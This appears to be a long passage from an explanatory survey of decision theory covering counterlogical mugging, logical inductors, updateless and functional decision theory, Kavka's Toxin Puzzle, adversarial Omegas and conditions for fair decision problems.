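The digit might not be stored in any single trader. An inductor sets its prices so that the traders' orders balance. Suppose a trader buys 1 − 2*p*² shares of some obscure sentence when the price is *p*, with a negative number meaning that it sells. If no one else trades in the sentence, the price must settle near 0.7071, where 2*p*² equals 1. This price is the square root of one half, although the trader only multiplied and subtracted. The essay suggests that groups of traders could likewise make a price encode the digits of π, and that another trader could read them off. Omega would then have to find the digit by looking at how all the traders' orders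 balance.

To make the lie consistent, Omega would have to change everything connected with the digit, then everything connected with those changes, until the lie extended to all of mathematics. It could instead change only the most obvious calculations of the digit. Some of the agent's calculations would then give the false digit and others the true one, and its beliefs would depend on which calculations Omega had changed.

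### Two inductors with the same policy

The essay illustrates this with two inductors, A and B, which both know that the true digit is 1. Most of the wealth in A belongs to traders whose calculations Omega's alteration does not change, while most of the wealth in B belongs to traders whose calculations it does change.

Omega now alters each inductor to find out what it would do if the digit were 0. A still gives a high probability to the digit being 1, so it takes the request for a sign that it is in an unreal case, and pays. B gives a high probability to the digit being 0, so it refuses. Omega therefore rewards A and gives B nothing. (The essay puts A's reward at $1, but under the rules it sets out earlier the reward is $2.)

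Both inductors follow the same rule from beliefs to actions. If *q* is the probability that the digit is 1, a policy of paying is worth 2*q* − (1 − *q*) dollars, or 3*q* − 1, so an agent should pay when *q* is above one third. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that an inductor's probability is the average of its traders' estimates, weighted by their wealth. If Omega misses 90 per cent of the wealth in A and 10 per cent of the wealth in B, the results are as follows:

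| | Inductor A | Inductor B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the digit is 1, before the alteration | about 100% | about 100% |
| Probability that the digit is 1, after the alteration | 90% | 10% |
| Value of paying at that probability | +$1.70 | −$0.70 |
| Action in Omega's prediction | Pays | Refuses |
| Actual reward | $2 | $0 |

A small difference in the traders can decide whether an inductor earns anything. An inductor would earn $2 if Omega missed 34 per cent of the wealth, but nothing if Omega missed 33 per cent.

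In Agent Simulates Predictor, two procedures that led to the same action could also earn different amounts, because Omega could foresee only one of them. But there Omega was trying to predict what the agent would really do. Here, whatever the digit is, A and B both calculate it correctly and act the same way. They act differently only when Omega tampers with them, which is why the essay calls the problem unfair.

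The difference in reward comes partly from the rule that A and B share, which makes payment depend on what they believe about the digit. An agent that pays regardless of what it believes earns $2 when the digit is 1, whether or not Omega's alteration reaches its calculations, and loses $1 when the digit is 0. Before the agent knows the digit, this policy has an expected value of 50 cents. If *h* is the probability that the agent's belief survives the alteration, the policy that A and B follow has an expected value of *h* dollars, since it earns $2 only when the digit is 1 and the belief survives. A and B's policy is better only if *h* is greater than one half. To estimate *h*, the agent needs to know a good deal about Omega's methods.

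### Whether the supposition means anything

The essay concludes that counterlogicals "don't exist", because each one depends on how the agent's beliefs happen to be implemented. On this view, problems that seem to require logical updatelessness are mainly about controlling the computation that the predictor runs, and the agent doesn't need to care about mathematically impossible worlds. The essay adds that you probably couldn't control what a simulated version of you did if it was convinced that the moon was about to hit the earth.

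But a supposition can be vague without being meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "If cats were able to talk, they would complain a lot" as an example of a counterfactual, and people understand the sentence even though it leaves open how cats came to talk. "If the digit were 0" is similarly open to several precise readings, and any particular Omega has to use one of them. Its program makes definite changes to the agent's program and gets a definite result. The essay therefore claims more than the examples of A and B establish. They show only that the words "if the digit were 0" do not determine what the agent would have done until Omega's program is specified.

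The vagueness is still a bigger problem here than with a coin. A coin could have landed tails in many ways, but all of them leave the agent's mind as it was before the toss, so Omega's prediction is the same. Different ways of making the digit 0 leave the agent with different beliefs, and Omega's payment depends on what the agent does with those beliefs.

Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible supposition a counterpossible. On the usual account, a counterfactual is true if, of the possible worlds where its first part holds, those most like ours are ones where its second part holds too. If the first part is impossible, there are no such worlds, so no counterexample exists and every counterpossible is true. "If the digit were 0, the agent would pay" and "If the digit were 0, the agent would refuse" are then both true, so Omega can't use them to decide whether to make a payment.

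Logical inductors have the same trouble with conditional probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues define the probability of X given Y as the probability of both divided by the probability of Y. They set it to 1 when Y has a probability of zero, partly on the grounds that anything follows from a contradiction. If an inductor for PA has become certain that the digit is 1, it therefore gives a probability of 1 to both "the agent pays" and "the agent refuses", each conditional on the digit being 0. Conditioning on a sentence with a tiny probability is not much safer. In one of their examples, an inductor that has not yet learned how "and" works gives Y a probability of 0.01 and "X and Y" a probability of 0.12. The ratio is 12, which they cap at 1.

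With a universal inductor, the agent can condition on a 0 at the distant position, because some strings begin like π and then depart from it. But the agent will then conclude that the string is not the expansion of π, just as someone who finds a wrong digit in a printed table of π concludes that the table is wrong, not that π is different.

Some philosophers add impossible worlds to the possible ones, so that some counterpossibles can be false. This avoids the conclusion that the agent would both pay and refuse, but it still requires deciding which impossible worlds are most like ours. In one such world all the agent's traders calculate a 0, and in another only the obvious ones do, so choosing between them amounts to choosing how Omega should alter the agent.

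Garrabrant's conjecture about short proofs was an attempt to make that choice by rule. For a distant digit, the rule gives sensible results at first, because the proof that the digit is not 0 is very long and the agent can work out what Omega would do if the digit were 0 well before it reaches the contradiction. An agent that already knows the digit has found the long proof, so it would have to disregard something it knows. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* also describes a case, the one behind Troll Bridge, in which a short proof leads to an implausible answer.

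### Supposing a different agent

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Schwarz asks why decision theorists should suppose impossible things at all. He is discussing Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory. Under this theory, an agent compares its options by asking what would happen if the theory recommended each of them. But the theory is a mathematical function that recommends only one option in a given problem, so the supposition that it recommends any other option is mathematically false.

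Schwarz has three worries about such suppositions:

1. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime and accept whatever follows, however absurd. By that standard, if the theory does not in fact recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, then supposing that it does implies that the large box is empty, that it contains a million dollars, and that it contains a round square.
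2. An agent that makes the supposition is presumably still certain of basic arithmetic, and basic arithmetic implies that the supposition is false. Its beliefs no longer obey the laws of probability.
3. The supposition covers every occasion on which anyone applies the theory to the problem. It is unclear whether the theory's recommendations for other problems should stay the same. If they change, an agent might choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

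These worries also apply to the digit. An agent that supposes the digit is 0 presumably still believes that the same series adds up to π, which implies that the digit is 1. It also has to decide whether the neighbouring digits stay the same.

Schwarz suggests a different supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This is possible, since some possible agents do choose A. *My Intuitions on Counterlogical Reasoning* shows why others thought they had to suppose something impossible. If an agent is deterministic, its algorithm's output for a given problem is a mathematical fact, so "this algorithm outputs A" is mathematically false whenever the algorithm outputs B. Schwarz's supposition avoids this only if the agent gives up the belief that it runs this particular algorithm. He notes that Yudkowsky and Soares hold this belief fixed under every supposition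 and don't explain why.

One possible reason is that the agent needs a link between itself and the prediction. Omega has examined one particular program. If the agent supposes that it runs a different program, it must also suppose that Omega examined that one, or it cannot infer anything about its reward. This added assumption seems reasonable and does not require any false mathematics.

Schwarz's suggestion deals with the agent's choice but not directly with the digit, since "the digit is 0" isn't about the agent. But we can extend it by using the statement "a machine that runs a modified copy of my program calculates a 0", which is contingent and which Omega can make true on a real computer. Omega's prediction is then an ordinary fact about what the modified copy does, and nobody has to imagine a different π. This fits the essay's view that the problem is about the predictor's computation.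 It also makes the trouble with A and B easy to state. The modified copy is a different program from the agent, so a decision the agent makes about its own conduct carries over only to the parts that Omega has left unchanged.

Schwarz would not accept the case for paying even if somebody solved these technical problems. He considers someone who can escape ruin by giving a blackmailer $1. Functional decision theory implies that the person should not pay, because people who would refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, since the person is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. By his standard, an agent that knows the digit is 0 should keep its dollar.

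### Choosing to pay before knowing

A reader of *Doubts about Updatelessness* described a version of the game in which Omega does not alter anything. At first, neither Omega nor the agent can work out anything about whether a certain digit of π is odd or even, but later everyone can tell. While Omega is still ignorant, it sets *p* to the probability that the agent will pay $1 if the digit is odd. Once the digit is known, the agent can choose to pay Omega $1 if it is odd. If it is even, Omega gives the agent $10 with probability *p*.

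If Omega estimates *p* correctly, the agent's expected gain at the start is ½ × 10*p* − ½ × *p* dollars, or 4.5*p*. This is highest, at $4.50, when the agent is certain to pay. Omega still thinks the odd case is possible when it considers that case, so it can use an ordinary conditional probability. It doesn't have to make a false calculation inside the agent or decide which traders to change.

An agent that chooses its policy at the start therefore avoids the difficulty about A and B. It decides to pay regardless of what it later calculates, and this holds for both hidden and exposed traders. The essay accepts a similar claim, that policy selection or self-modification can solve sufficiently hard cases. It adds that they can't do so "in a really principled way", because counterlogicals don't exist.

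Even this agent is somewhat vulnerable if Omega insists on altering calculations. An alteration that spread through enough of mathematics could damage the part of the agent that chose the policy or the part that carries it out. A change limited to calculations of one distant digit would affect neither part, because the agent chose its policy without using the digit.

An agent that knows the digit from the start also does worse in the reader's version. It did well against the essay's Omega by noticing that the reported digit was wrong, but the reader's Omega never reports a wrong digit. This Omega asks what the agent will do if the digit is odd. In that case the agent would have known from the start that it was odd and would refuse to pay, so Omega sets *p* close to zero. When the digit is even, the agent gets nothing, whereas an agent that had committed itself before knowing the digit would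 get $10. The outcome the essay calls best is available only against an Omega that makes detectable mistakes.

Controlling the predictor's computation doesn't fully replace caring about the other world. If the digit is even, the agent's disposition to pay affects how much Omega gives it. If the digit is odd, the disposition affects *p* just as much, but Omega never uses *p*, so controlling it gains the agent nothing. An agent that knows the digit is odd and still hands over the dollar must be giving weight to the even case, or following a policy that gave weight to it earlier. The essay doesn't need this weight because its agent never makes a real payment.

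An agent that chooses its policy before learning the digit doesn't have to care about a world it knows to be impossible, because both values are still open when it chooses. It only has to keep following the policy afterwards. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* considers how long one would be willing to do this if Omega repeated the mugging every week with the same digit. The agent would then pay $100 a week for the sake of a world in which that one digit was different. Under the usual assumptions, an updateless agent keeps paying forever. The post asks whether the other value of the digit will still feel "just as real" after many weeks, and predicts that many people who would pay once will eventually feel they are wasting their money.

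A commenter on the same post suggested that this might have more to do with size than with repetition. If the agent's probabilities are thought of as the result of a bargain between its possible selves, the self that pays might agree to give up $100 so that the other can have $10,000, but not agree to do so any number of times. The commenter also noted that learning could matter when the mugging depends on a digit. An agent might be able to calculate the digit after a thousand days, and would refuse if Omega made its first offer after that. Whether the agent pays can therefore depend on whether Omega makes the offer before the agent has calculated the digit, whereas with a coin the agent learns nothing relevant as time passes.

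## What to learn before choosing a policy

An agent that expects a mugging can benefit from learning some things beforehand, though calculating the digit too soon can make the agent lose Omega's reward. Whether a piece of information helps or harms the agent depends on how Omega works out what the agent would have done.

### A clue to the decisive bit

The 2018 essay that described inductors A and B gives a simple example. The stakes are the same as in its other game, $1 to pay on a 0 and $2 to gain on a 1, but a random bit replaces the digit. Before the game, the agent may look at another bit, the clue, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches the decisive bit 75 per cent of the time.

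Suppose that Omega's supposition leaves the clue alone. When the decisive bit is 1, Omega asks what the agent would have done if it had seen the same clue but the decisive bit had been 0. The value of a policy of paying then depends on the clue:

- If the clue is 1, paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25.
- If the clue is 0, paying is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25.

An agent that always pays gets the average of these, $0.50. An agent that pays only when the clue is 1 gets $1.25 half the time and nothing the other half. That averages $0.625, so the clue is worth $0.125.

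A perfectly reliable clue would raise the average to $1, because the agent would adopt a policy of paying only after a clue of 1, and Omega never asks for money after that clue. This is the bluff from the previous section, with a clue in place of the agent's own calculation. A clue that was right less than two thirds of the time would be worth nothing, because the agent would do best to pay regardless of what it showed.

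Now suppose that Omega always imagines a clue of 0, whatever the agent really saw. The essay then recommends choosing a policy before looking at the clue. To see why, consider a policy of paying only when the clue is 0, with the same stakes. The decisive bit is 1 half the time, and Omega then always finds that the agent would have paid, which is worth ½ × $2 = $1. The agent loses $1 when both bits are 0, which happens ½ × ¾ = ⅜ of the time and costs $0.375 on average. The policy is worth $1 − $0.375 = $0.625.

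An agent that looks at the clue before choosing does not find this policy. If it sees a 0, it thinks the decisive bit is probably 0 as well, values paying at −$0.25, and refuses. If it sees a 1, it also refuses, because paying could cost it $1 and cannot earn it anything, since Omega never considers what the agent does after a 1. Omega imagines a clue of 0 and correctly predicts that the agent would refuse, so the agent earns nothing.

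| Policy | Average gain if Omega keeps the real clue | Average gain if Omega always imagines a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Pay only if the clue is 1 | +$0.625 | −$0.125 |
| Pay only if the clue is 0 | −$0.125 | +$0.625 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

The agent loses money only if it lets the clue change the probabilities it uses to choose its policy. Seeing the clue is harmless in itself, and the agent has to look at it at some point because the best policy in the last column uses it.

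### When information cannot hurt

The essay generalises the case in which Omega keeps the clue. Let *x* be the information that Omega's supposition leaves unchanged, and let *y* be the information that the supposition may change, such as the decisive bit. A partial policy σ assigns an action to each possible *y*. The essay assumes that the agent's reward depends only on σ and *y*. If V(σ, *x*) is the expected reward from σ given *x*, then:

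```
average over x of ( the highest V(σ, x) for that x )
    is at least
the highest, over all σ, of ( the average over x of V(σ, x) )
```

The first line is what an agent expects to get if it learns *x* and then chooses a partial policy. The last line is what it expects to get if it chooses without learning *x*, when it has to use the same σ for every *x*. Knowing *x* never forces the agent to do worse, because it can still use that σ every time, and it does better if another σ suits a particular *x* better. In the example, the agent expects $0.625 if it learns *x* first and $0.50 if it doesn't.

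This is the usual proof that free information never has negative value, with partial policies in place of actions. As in any mugging, the agent must still choose its partial policy before it acts on *y*.

The proof fails when Omega always imagines a clue of 0. The reward after a clue of 1 then depends on what the agent would have done after a clue of 0, so the agent cannot work out the best response to each clue separately.

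The essay concludes from this result that an agent in a counterlogical mugging will learn as much as it can about whatever mathematics Omega's supposition preserves before choosing its policy. It cautions that the proof assumes classical probability and does not strictly cover logical inductors. In classical probability, an agent's belief before looking is the average of the beliefs it might have after looking. The agent in the example gives the decisive bit a 50 per cent chance of being 1, the average of 75 and 25. A logical inductor changes its prices by running longer, and its prices on any particular early day may be a poor estimate of the average of its later ones, so it could misjudge what further calculation is worth.

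### Demonstration flips of a biased coin

Demski and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start. Omega lets the agent watch several demonstration flips before the flip that decides the mugging. The stakes are the usual $10 after heads and $100 after tails.

In Version A, Omega considers only what the agent would have done after the demonstration flips it actually saw. The agent should therefore estimate the bias from those flips. If it then gives heads a probability of *h*, paying is worth 100 − 110*h* dollars, as it was with the digit of π. The agent should pay if *h* is below 10/11.

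Only a very lopsided record would change the decision. When all biases are equally likely beforehand, the probability of heads after *k* heads in *n* flips is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Nine heads in a row bring it to exactly 10/11, and after a tenth the agent should refuse. The information is worth very little here. Watching ten flips raises the agent's expected gain from $45 to about $45.08, and knowing the exact bias would raise it only to about $45.45.

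In Version B, Omega considers every record of demonstration flips the agent might have seen. After tails, it gives the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's total probability of paying across those records. Demski and colleagues conclude that the agent should ignore the flips and always pay, as in the original mugging. Paying after a record that occurs with probability *r* raises the expected reward by ½ × $100 × *r*, or 50*r* dollars, because tails comes up half the time overall. The expected cost is at most 10*r* dollars, even if the record makes heads almost certain, so paying is right after every record.

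They describe the evidence in Version B as irrelevant, but this depends partly on the stakes. If the reward were $15, paying after a given record would add only 7.5*r* dollars. After ten heads in a row, the chance of heads is 11/12 and paying costs about 9.2*r* dollars, so the agent would do better to refuse after that record and pay after most others. The flips would be irrelevant for any reward above $10 if Omega weighted each record by how often it comes before heads instead of how often it occurs.

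Demski and colleagues also give two conditions for an updateless agent to act as if it had updated. Its choice must affect only what happens after the actual observation, and must not change how likely each observation is. In the bit example, when Omega keeps the clue, paying after a 1 changes the result only after a 1. When Omega always imagines a 0, paying after a 0 loses an average of $0.25 when the clue is 0 but gains $1.50 when the clue is 1. An agent that has updated on a 0 counts only the loss.

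Both examples support the same rule: before choosing a policy, the agent should update on exactly the information that Omega's supposition updates on.

### Knowing how Omega reasons

To follow this rule, the agent has to know how Omega makes its supposition. A mistake about this can be expensive. In the table of policies, an agent that pays only on a clue of 1 gains $0.625 on average from one Omega and loses $0.125 on average to the other.

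If the agent is unsure of Omega's method, it can assign probabilities to the possibilities. Let *s* be the probability that Omega keeps the real clue, and suppose that otherwise Omega always imagines a 0. Paying only on a 1 is then worth 0.625*s* − 0.125(1 − *s*) dollars, which is more than the $0.50 from always paying only if *s* is above five sixths. Paying only on a 0 is best if *s* is below one sixth. In between, the agent should ignore the clue and always pay. The clue is therefore useful only if the agent is more than 83 per cent sure of Omega's method.

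The rule answers Demski's question about primality tests if the agent knows Omega's method. Suppose the stakes are again $10 if the number is composite and $1,000 if it is prime, and that when the number is prime, Omega imagines it to be composite but still not divisible by 2 or 3. The agent should then test for those two factors, refuse if it finds one, and pay otherwise. For numbers close to 10^100, this policy is worth about $1.05 on average before any testing. If Omega also leaves the result of the test for 5 unchanged, the agent should run that test too, and the value rises to about $1.72. The agent should run as many tests as Omega leaves unchanged. But Omega may have no principled way to decide which results to leave unchanged, as with the digits of π in the last section.

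Demski and colleagues say that they do not yet know how to make an agent follow the rule for its own calculations, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when beliefs change through thinking alone. They therefore treat the agent's whole belief state as the observation, so that a policy maps belief states to actions. But the agent cannot look up how likely it is to end up in a given belief state, which it needs to compare policies. At any time, a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all of those prices would be far longer than any sentence it has priced.

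Demski and colleagues describe unpublished work by Eisenstat, called Bayesian Logical Induction, that adds rules for the probabilities of these very long sentences. Under these rules, the inductor's changes of belief can again count as updates on observations. That deals with the size problem, but the agent also has to predict sensibly what would happen if it acted in a certain way in a certain state of belief. They conjecture that further rules would help. One, proposed by Soto, is that an agent that believes a general statement should believe each instance of it equally strongly, even when the instance is a very long sentence.

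### Omega's ignorance or the agent's own

The bit and the biased coin came with stated probabilities, but with a mathematical fact the agent also has to decide what odds to give the alternative. The commenters on *Two Types of Updatelessness* disagreed about where to get those odds. The commenter who wanted to use Omega's choice of fact imagined Omega saying that it would have paid $100 if the second prime number were 4, but only to an agent that would otherwise have given it $1. The second prime is 3, so to give 4 a substantial probability, the agent would have to imagine a very artificial state of ignorance about numbers.

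Asking how Omega came to pick this fact avoids that problem, but the agent must then decide what to forget. It knows that Omega asked about the second prime, and must set that knowledge aside before asking what else Omega might have chosen. The participant did not know how to do this, or how much further back to go. If the agent also set aside what it knows about Omega's origins, it could end up reasoning from the initial conditions of the universe.

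The reply defended using the agent's own prior on the grounds that updateless decision theory is meant to leave the agent no reason to replace its way of deciding. An agent that picks the best policy by its own prior already behaves as it would have wanted to make itself behave. Using Omega's beliefs could commit it to bad deals, such as the earlier one of paying $10 for the sake of $1 million in a very unlikely world. That deal is worthwhile by the agent's own prior only if the prior gives the unlikely world a probability above about one in 100,000.

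The mugging with demonstration flips suggests that both sides were partly right. Omega's method determines which facts the agent should treat as settled when it chooses, but the agent compares its *own* probability of heads with 10/11. How Omega picks its question also matters as evidence. An agent should not pay an Omega that searches for false statements. But if Omega's selection process is fair, and equally likely to pick true statements, the agent might sensibly pay even when the statement is an obvious contradiction, because paying does well on average as a policy. The defender of the agent's own prior made this point about fair selection, and added that an agent that already knows which mugging it is in may respond differently from one that considers that mugging as one of many.

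The case is harder if Omega gives the imagined agent a different prior, one that makes the unlikely world seem likely. The real agent would like that version of itself to pay. The defender considered this unfair, since no agent can do well in general if Omega edits its brain at will. The defender suggested that an agent is flawed if it regrets decisions caused by belief changes it could foresee in its normal operation. By this test, Omega may show a copy of the agent any evidence the agent expects it might see, but should not replace the copy's prior.

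The defender then wondered whether an agent could bargain with its edited copy. Each controls whether the other gets its money, much as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so two agents with similar decision theories might both agree to pay. The agent would then often act as the first participant had recommended. The defender thought it would still refuse to pay an Omega that was very likely to ask for money and very unlikely to give any.

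### A prior that can learn

All these calculations assume that the agent's prior matches the problem. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* points out that this assumption hides difficulties a real agent would face. A counterfactual mugging usually begins with Omega reporting how the coin landed. To apply updateless decision theory, people then construct a prior in which the coin is still equally likely to land either way and nothing else is relevant. A real agent would have to learn that it was in such a game, which requires a broad prior. But a broad prior also contains strange possibilities, and an updateless agent never stops giving them weight.

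In Demski's Lizard World example, an agent's prior gives it a 50 per cent chance of finding itself on Earth and a 50 per cent chance of finding itself among lizards who value updating for its own sake. The lizards reward the agent if its policy is to act elsewhere as an updating agent would. Suppose that Omega's game on Earth is worth $45 to an agent that pays. If the lizards' reward is more than $45, an updateless agent on Earth will refuse to pay, even though it can see that there are no lizards. If the prior probability of Lizard World were one in a million, a reward of about $45 million would be enough to make the agent refuse.

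The rule about Omega's supposition does not help here. The lizards reward the agent for what it would do on Earth, so their supposition changes which world the agent is in. Under the rule, the agent therefore can't use its observation that it is on Earth. This is good advice if the prior is right about the lizards, but if the prior is unreasonable and the lizards don't exist, the agent will keep losing Omega's game for a reward it can never receive.

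A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* replied that any Bayesian can have a foolish prior. For example, an agent might never eat apples because it thinks a god who otherwise never intervenes will reward it after death for abstaining. Demski accepted that this was a problem for everyone, but thought Lizard World was an additional, harder problem for updateless agents. An updating agent drops the lizards from its calculations as soon as it sees Earth, but it may never see anything on Earth that counts against the god.

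Demski therefore considers a condition he calls Eventual Learning. At time *t*, the agent chooses updatelessly using the beliefs it had at an earlier time, *f*(*t*), and *f*(*t*) grows without limit. If *f*(*t*) is half of *t*, then in week 100 the agent uses its beliefs from week 50, so it treats a coin tossed in week 100 as undecided and pays in a mugging that depends on it. If Omega keeps asking for money because of that toss, the agent stops paying in week 200, when it uses its beliefs from week 100. It also stops obeying the lizards once the earlier beliefs it uses include the fact that it is on Earth. This is close to policy selection, with *f* again determining how much the agent takes as known. Demski offers the condition to show that updateless agents can fail to learn, and does not claim that rational agents must satisfy it.

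Demski imagines an opponent who objects that an updateless agent departs from the locally best action only when it has a good reason, and that Eventual Learning makes it ignore such reasons. He answers that a reason is only as good as the prior it comes from. He asks the opponent to suppose that people are building an updateless AI and have narrowed the human prior down to two candidates, one of which would lead to catastrophe. The opponent agrees that the AI should find out which prior is correct and use that one, instead of giving each a weight of one half forever. Demski thinks people are in the same position with their own priors, because they are still working out which beliefs they endorse.

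Another commenter doubted that this made updating safe, because some predictor might punish an agent for updating on which prior it endorses, just as Omega can punish it for updating on a coin flip. In the general case, the commenter argued, an agent cannot tell in advance which updates are safe. Demski was willing to assume that nobody punishes this particular update, provided that the resulting theory still behaved fairly sensibly if someone did. He thought that in repeated muggings an agent could pay some of the time and get part of the benefit without sacrificing too much in any one world. The commenter replied that in each mugging the agent must still either use the information or not, and recommended studying which updates are safe for humans in their actual environment.

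One participant proposed that the agent keep its prior about physical facts but learn freely about logic. It would then pay in a mugging that depends on a coin flip, and refuse in one that depends on a digit it has had time to calculate. The participant believed that an existing formal criterion leads to something like Eventual Learning, but had not yet proved it.

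## Rewards for how an agent thinks, and which problems count as fair

### A million dollars for an intention

In most of the cases so far, Omega pays for what the agent does or would do. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes an offer that pays for a state of mind. A billionaire shows a man a vial of toxin that would make him painfully ill for a day but do him no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay him $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, he intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner, which Kavka assumes is perfectly reliable, checks for the intention. The man may change his mind once he has the money.

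| | Drinks the toxin | Does not drink |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to drink at midnight | $1 million and a day of illness | $1 million |
| Did not intend to drink | A day of illness | Nothing |

The man does better in both rows if he doesn't drink, just as two-boxing brings $1,000 more in each row of the table for Newcomb's problem. But if he realizes this tonight and plans to change his mind in the morning, he does not intend to drink, and the scanner will find no intention.

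Kavka rules out the obvious ways around this. The contract forbids the man to give himself a separate reason to drink, such as by hiring a hitman to kill him if he doesn't. It also forbids him to have a hypnotist implant the intention or to make himself forget the relevant facts. He has no evidence from earlier offers that the people who drink are the ones who get paid.

Kavka concludes that people cannot form an intention just because they want to have it. He regards an intention as a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting. If it were instead a command that one gives oneself, the man could watch the clock and give the command at midnight. The million dollars gives the man a reason to intend to drink, but when the time comes he will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. Kavka argues that reasons for acting constrain intentions much as evidence constrains beliefs.

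An updateless agent can get the money. It compares policies using its beliefs from before midnight, when drinking is worth $1 million less a day of illness and not drinking is worth nothing. It chooses to drink and will follow through, so the scanner finds an intention. Unlike the agent that pays Omega $10, the agent that falls ill has received the million. An objector will still say that the illness is pointless once the money is in the bank, just as they would about paying the $10.

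This solution treats the scanner as a predictor of actions. The puzzle differs from Newcomb's problem only when the man's action doesn't match his intention. He keeps the million if he sincerely intends at midnight to drink but loses his nerve by the afternoon, and he gets only the illness if he drinks on a whim without having intended to. The billionaire is therefore paying for the man's intention, which his behaviour the next day may not reveal.

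A less reliable scanner weakens the incentive without removing it. Wapner (2024) reports current estimates that lie detection is 70 to 80 per cent accurate, though accuracy is hard to measure and depends partly on the examiner's skill. Suppose the man must declare that he intends to drink, and a detector judges his honesty correctly 75 per cent of the time. A sincere declaration is then worth $750,000 on average and a false one $250,000. Forming the intention therefore adds $500,000, which still outweighs a day of illness.

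### Omegas that punish a decision theory

The man in Kavka's puzzle can at least try to form the intention. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, mentions a more extreme case he calls "mind police", in which a powerful Omega destroys any agent it judges to be using decision theory X. An agent that uses X cannot save itself by choosing well, because Omega ignores its choices.

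No procedure can do best against every Omega that bases rewards on which procedure an agent uses. For any procedure X, we can construct an Omega that gives $1 million to every agent except those that use X. Any other procedure, however foolish, then earns more than X. This is a poor reason to give up X, because we can construct a similar Omega against any replacement.

In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Skalse (2021) reaches a similar conclusion without an Omega that examines the agent. The agent may take only one of two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box is empty if theory X permits taking it, and otherwise holds $2,000. The agent knows all this.

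| What X permits | Contents of the opaque box | What a follower of X gets | What another agent could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Nothing | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | Nothing | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

In the first two rows, a theory that recommends the opposite of X earns $1,000 more. In the third, a theory that always takes the transparent box does at least as well as X and sometimes better. Adding an exception to X for this problem gives a new theory, but somebody can then set up a new pair of boxes for that theory. If the theory's advice depends on the agent's prior, the rule for filling the box can depend on the prior too.

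This problem is harder to dismiss than the mind police. Whoever fills the boxes only needs to work out what X permits, without knowing which theory the agent follows or predicting the agent. Everyone who takes the same box gets the same amount, and followers of X could make a better choice. Skalse therefore thinks that anyone who calls the problem unfair should give a principle that excludes it.

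Skalse considers two other replies. One is that a follower of X and a follower of a rival theory Y face different problems. The boxes are identical and both agents see the same things, but if each knows its own theory, they have different beliefs about what the opaque box holds, given that they take it. This reply also rules out some familiar comparisons, such as the one between a one-boxer and a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem. If these agents know their own theories, they can predict their own choices and infer what the large box contains, so they would not be facing the same problem either.

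The other reply is that X gives the right advice if it recommends the transparent box, because its followers then get $1,000 and would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. But a follower of Y who takes the opaque box and gets $2,000 has hardly made a mistake, so the rational choice would depend on which theory the agent already follows. Skalse suspects this amounts to saying that the two agents face different problems.

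### Three ideas of a fair problem

Demski and colleagues call a problem fair if success depends only on the agent's rationality. Punishing agents for walking east would be fair, since an agent can walk in some other direction, but punishing them for being written in C++ instead of Python would be unfair. They apply the same test to the details of an agent's thinking, which Yudkowsky called its "ritual of cognition" in his 2010 paper on timeless decision theory.

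Yudkowsky's paper gives an example of a reward that depends on how the agent chooses. A predictor puts $1 million in box A only if it expects the agent to choose by taking whichever box comes first alphabetically. An agent that takes box A because it calculated that box A is worth the most gets nothing, although an agent that went by the alphabet would take the same box.

To exclude such cases, Yudkowsky distinguished problems by what their payoffs may depend on. In an action-determined problem, payoffs depend only on what the agent has actually done, and causal decision theory does as well as any other theory. In a decision-determined problem, payoffs may also depend on the sort of choice the agent makes in a decision it really faces, even if they are based on a prediction of that choice. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined in its usual form. Nozick's original version is not, because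 the predictor penalises a way of deciding by leaving the large box empty if it expects the agent to toss a coin.

Counterfactual mugging falls outside both classes. After tails, Omega's payment depends on how the agent would have answered a request it never receives. A class that includes this case has to let payoffs depend on the agent's whole policy.

| What the payoffs may depend on | A case that this admits | The theory that fits it |
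|---|---|---|
| Actions already taken | An ordinary bet | Causal decision theory |
| Choices in decisions the agent really faces | Newcomb's problem | Timeless decision theory |
| Choices in any situation the agent might face | Counterfactual mugging | Updateless decision theory |

### Policy Fairness

Demski and colleagues state a condition for the last of these classes, which they need for their theorems about agents that don't want to rewrite themselves. They first define a policy's effective behaviour, eff(π). Each action that modifies the agent has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. In their example, a robot alters its own circuits with a soldering iron, and the counterpart is pretending to use the iron.

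To find eff(π), replace a self-modifying action with its harmless counterpart, and write the responses it would have forced on the agent directly into the policy. Repeat this until no self-modifying actions remain. The result must exist and be unique, so the definition excludes endless chains of modifications and modifications whose result depends on the order in which one removes them. The condition, called Policy Fairness, is then:

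```
if    eff(π1) = eff(π2)
then  E_p( u | π* = π1 ) = E_p( u | π* = π2 )
```

Policies with equal effective behaviour must therefore have equal expected utility. Suppose a robot faces counterfactual mugging. Under π1, it would refuse to pay after heads, but it rewires itself before the toss so that it will pay. Under π2, it only pretends to rewire itself and pays after heads anyway. Removing the self-modification from π1 gives π2, so their effective behaviour is the same. In the usual game both policies are worth $45, which satisfies the condition. If Omega gave a $5 bonus to robots that had rewired themselves, π1 would be worth $50 and π2 only $45, so the game would be unfair.

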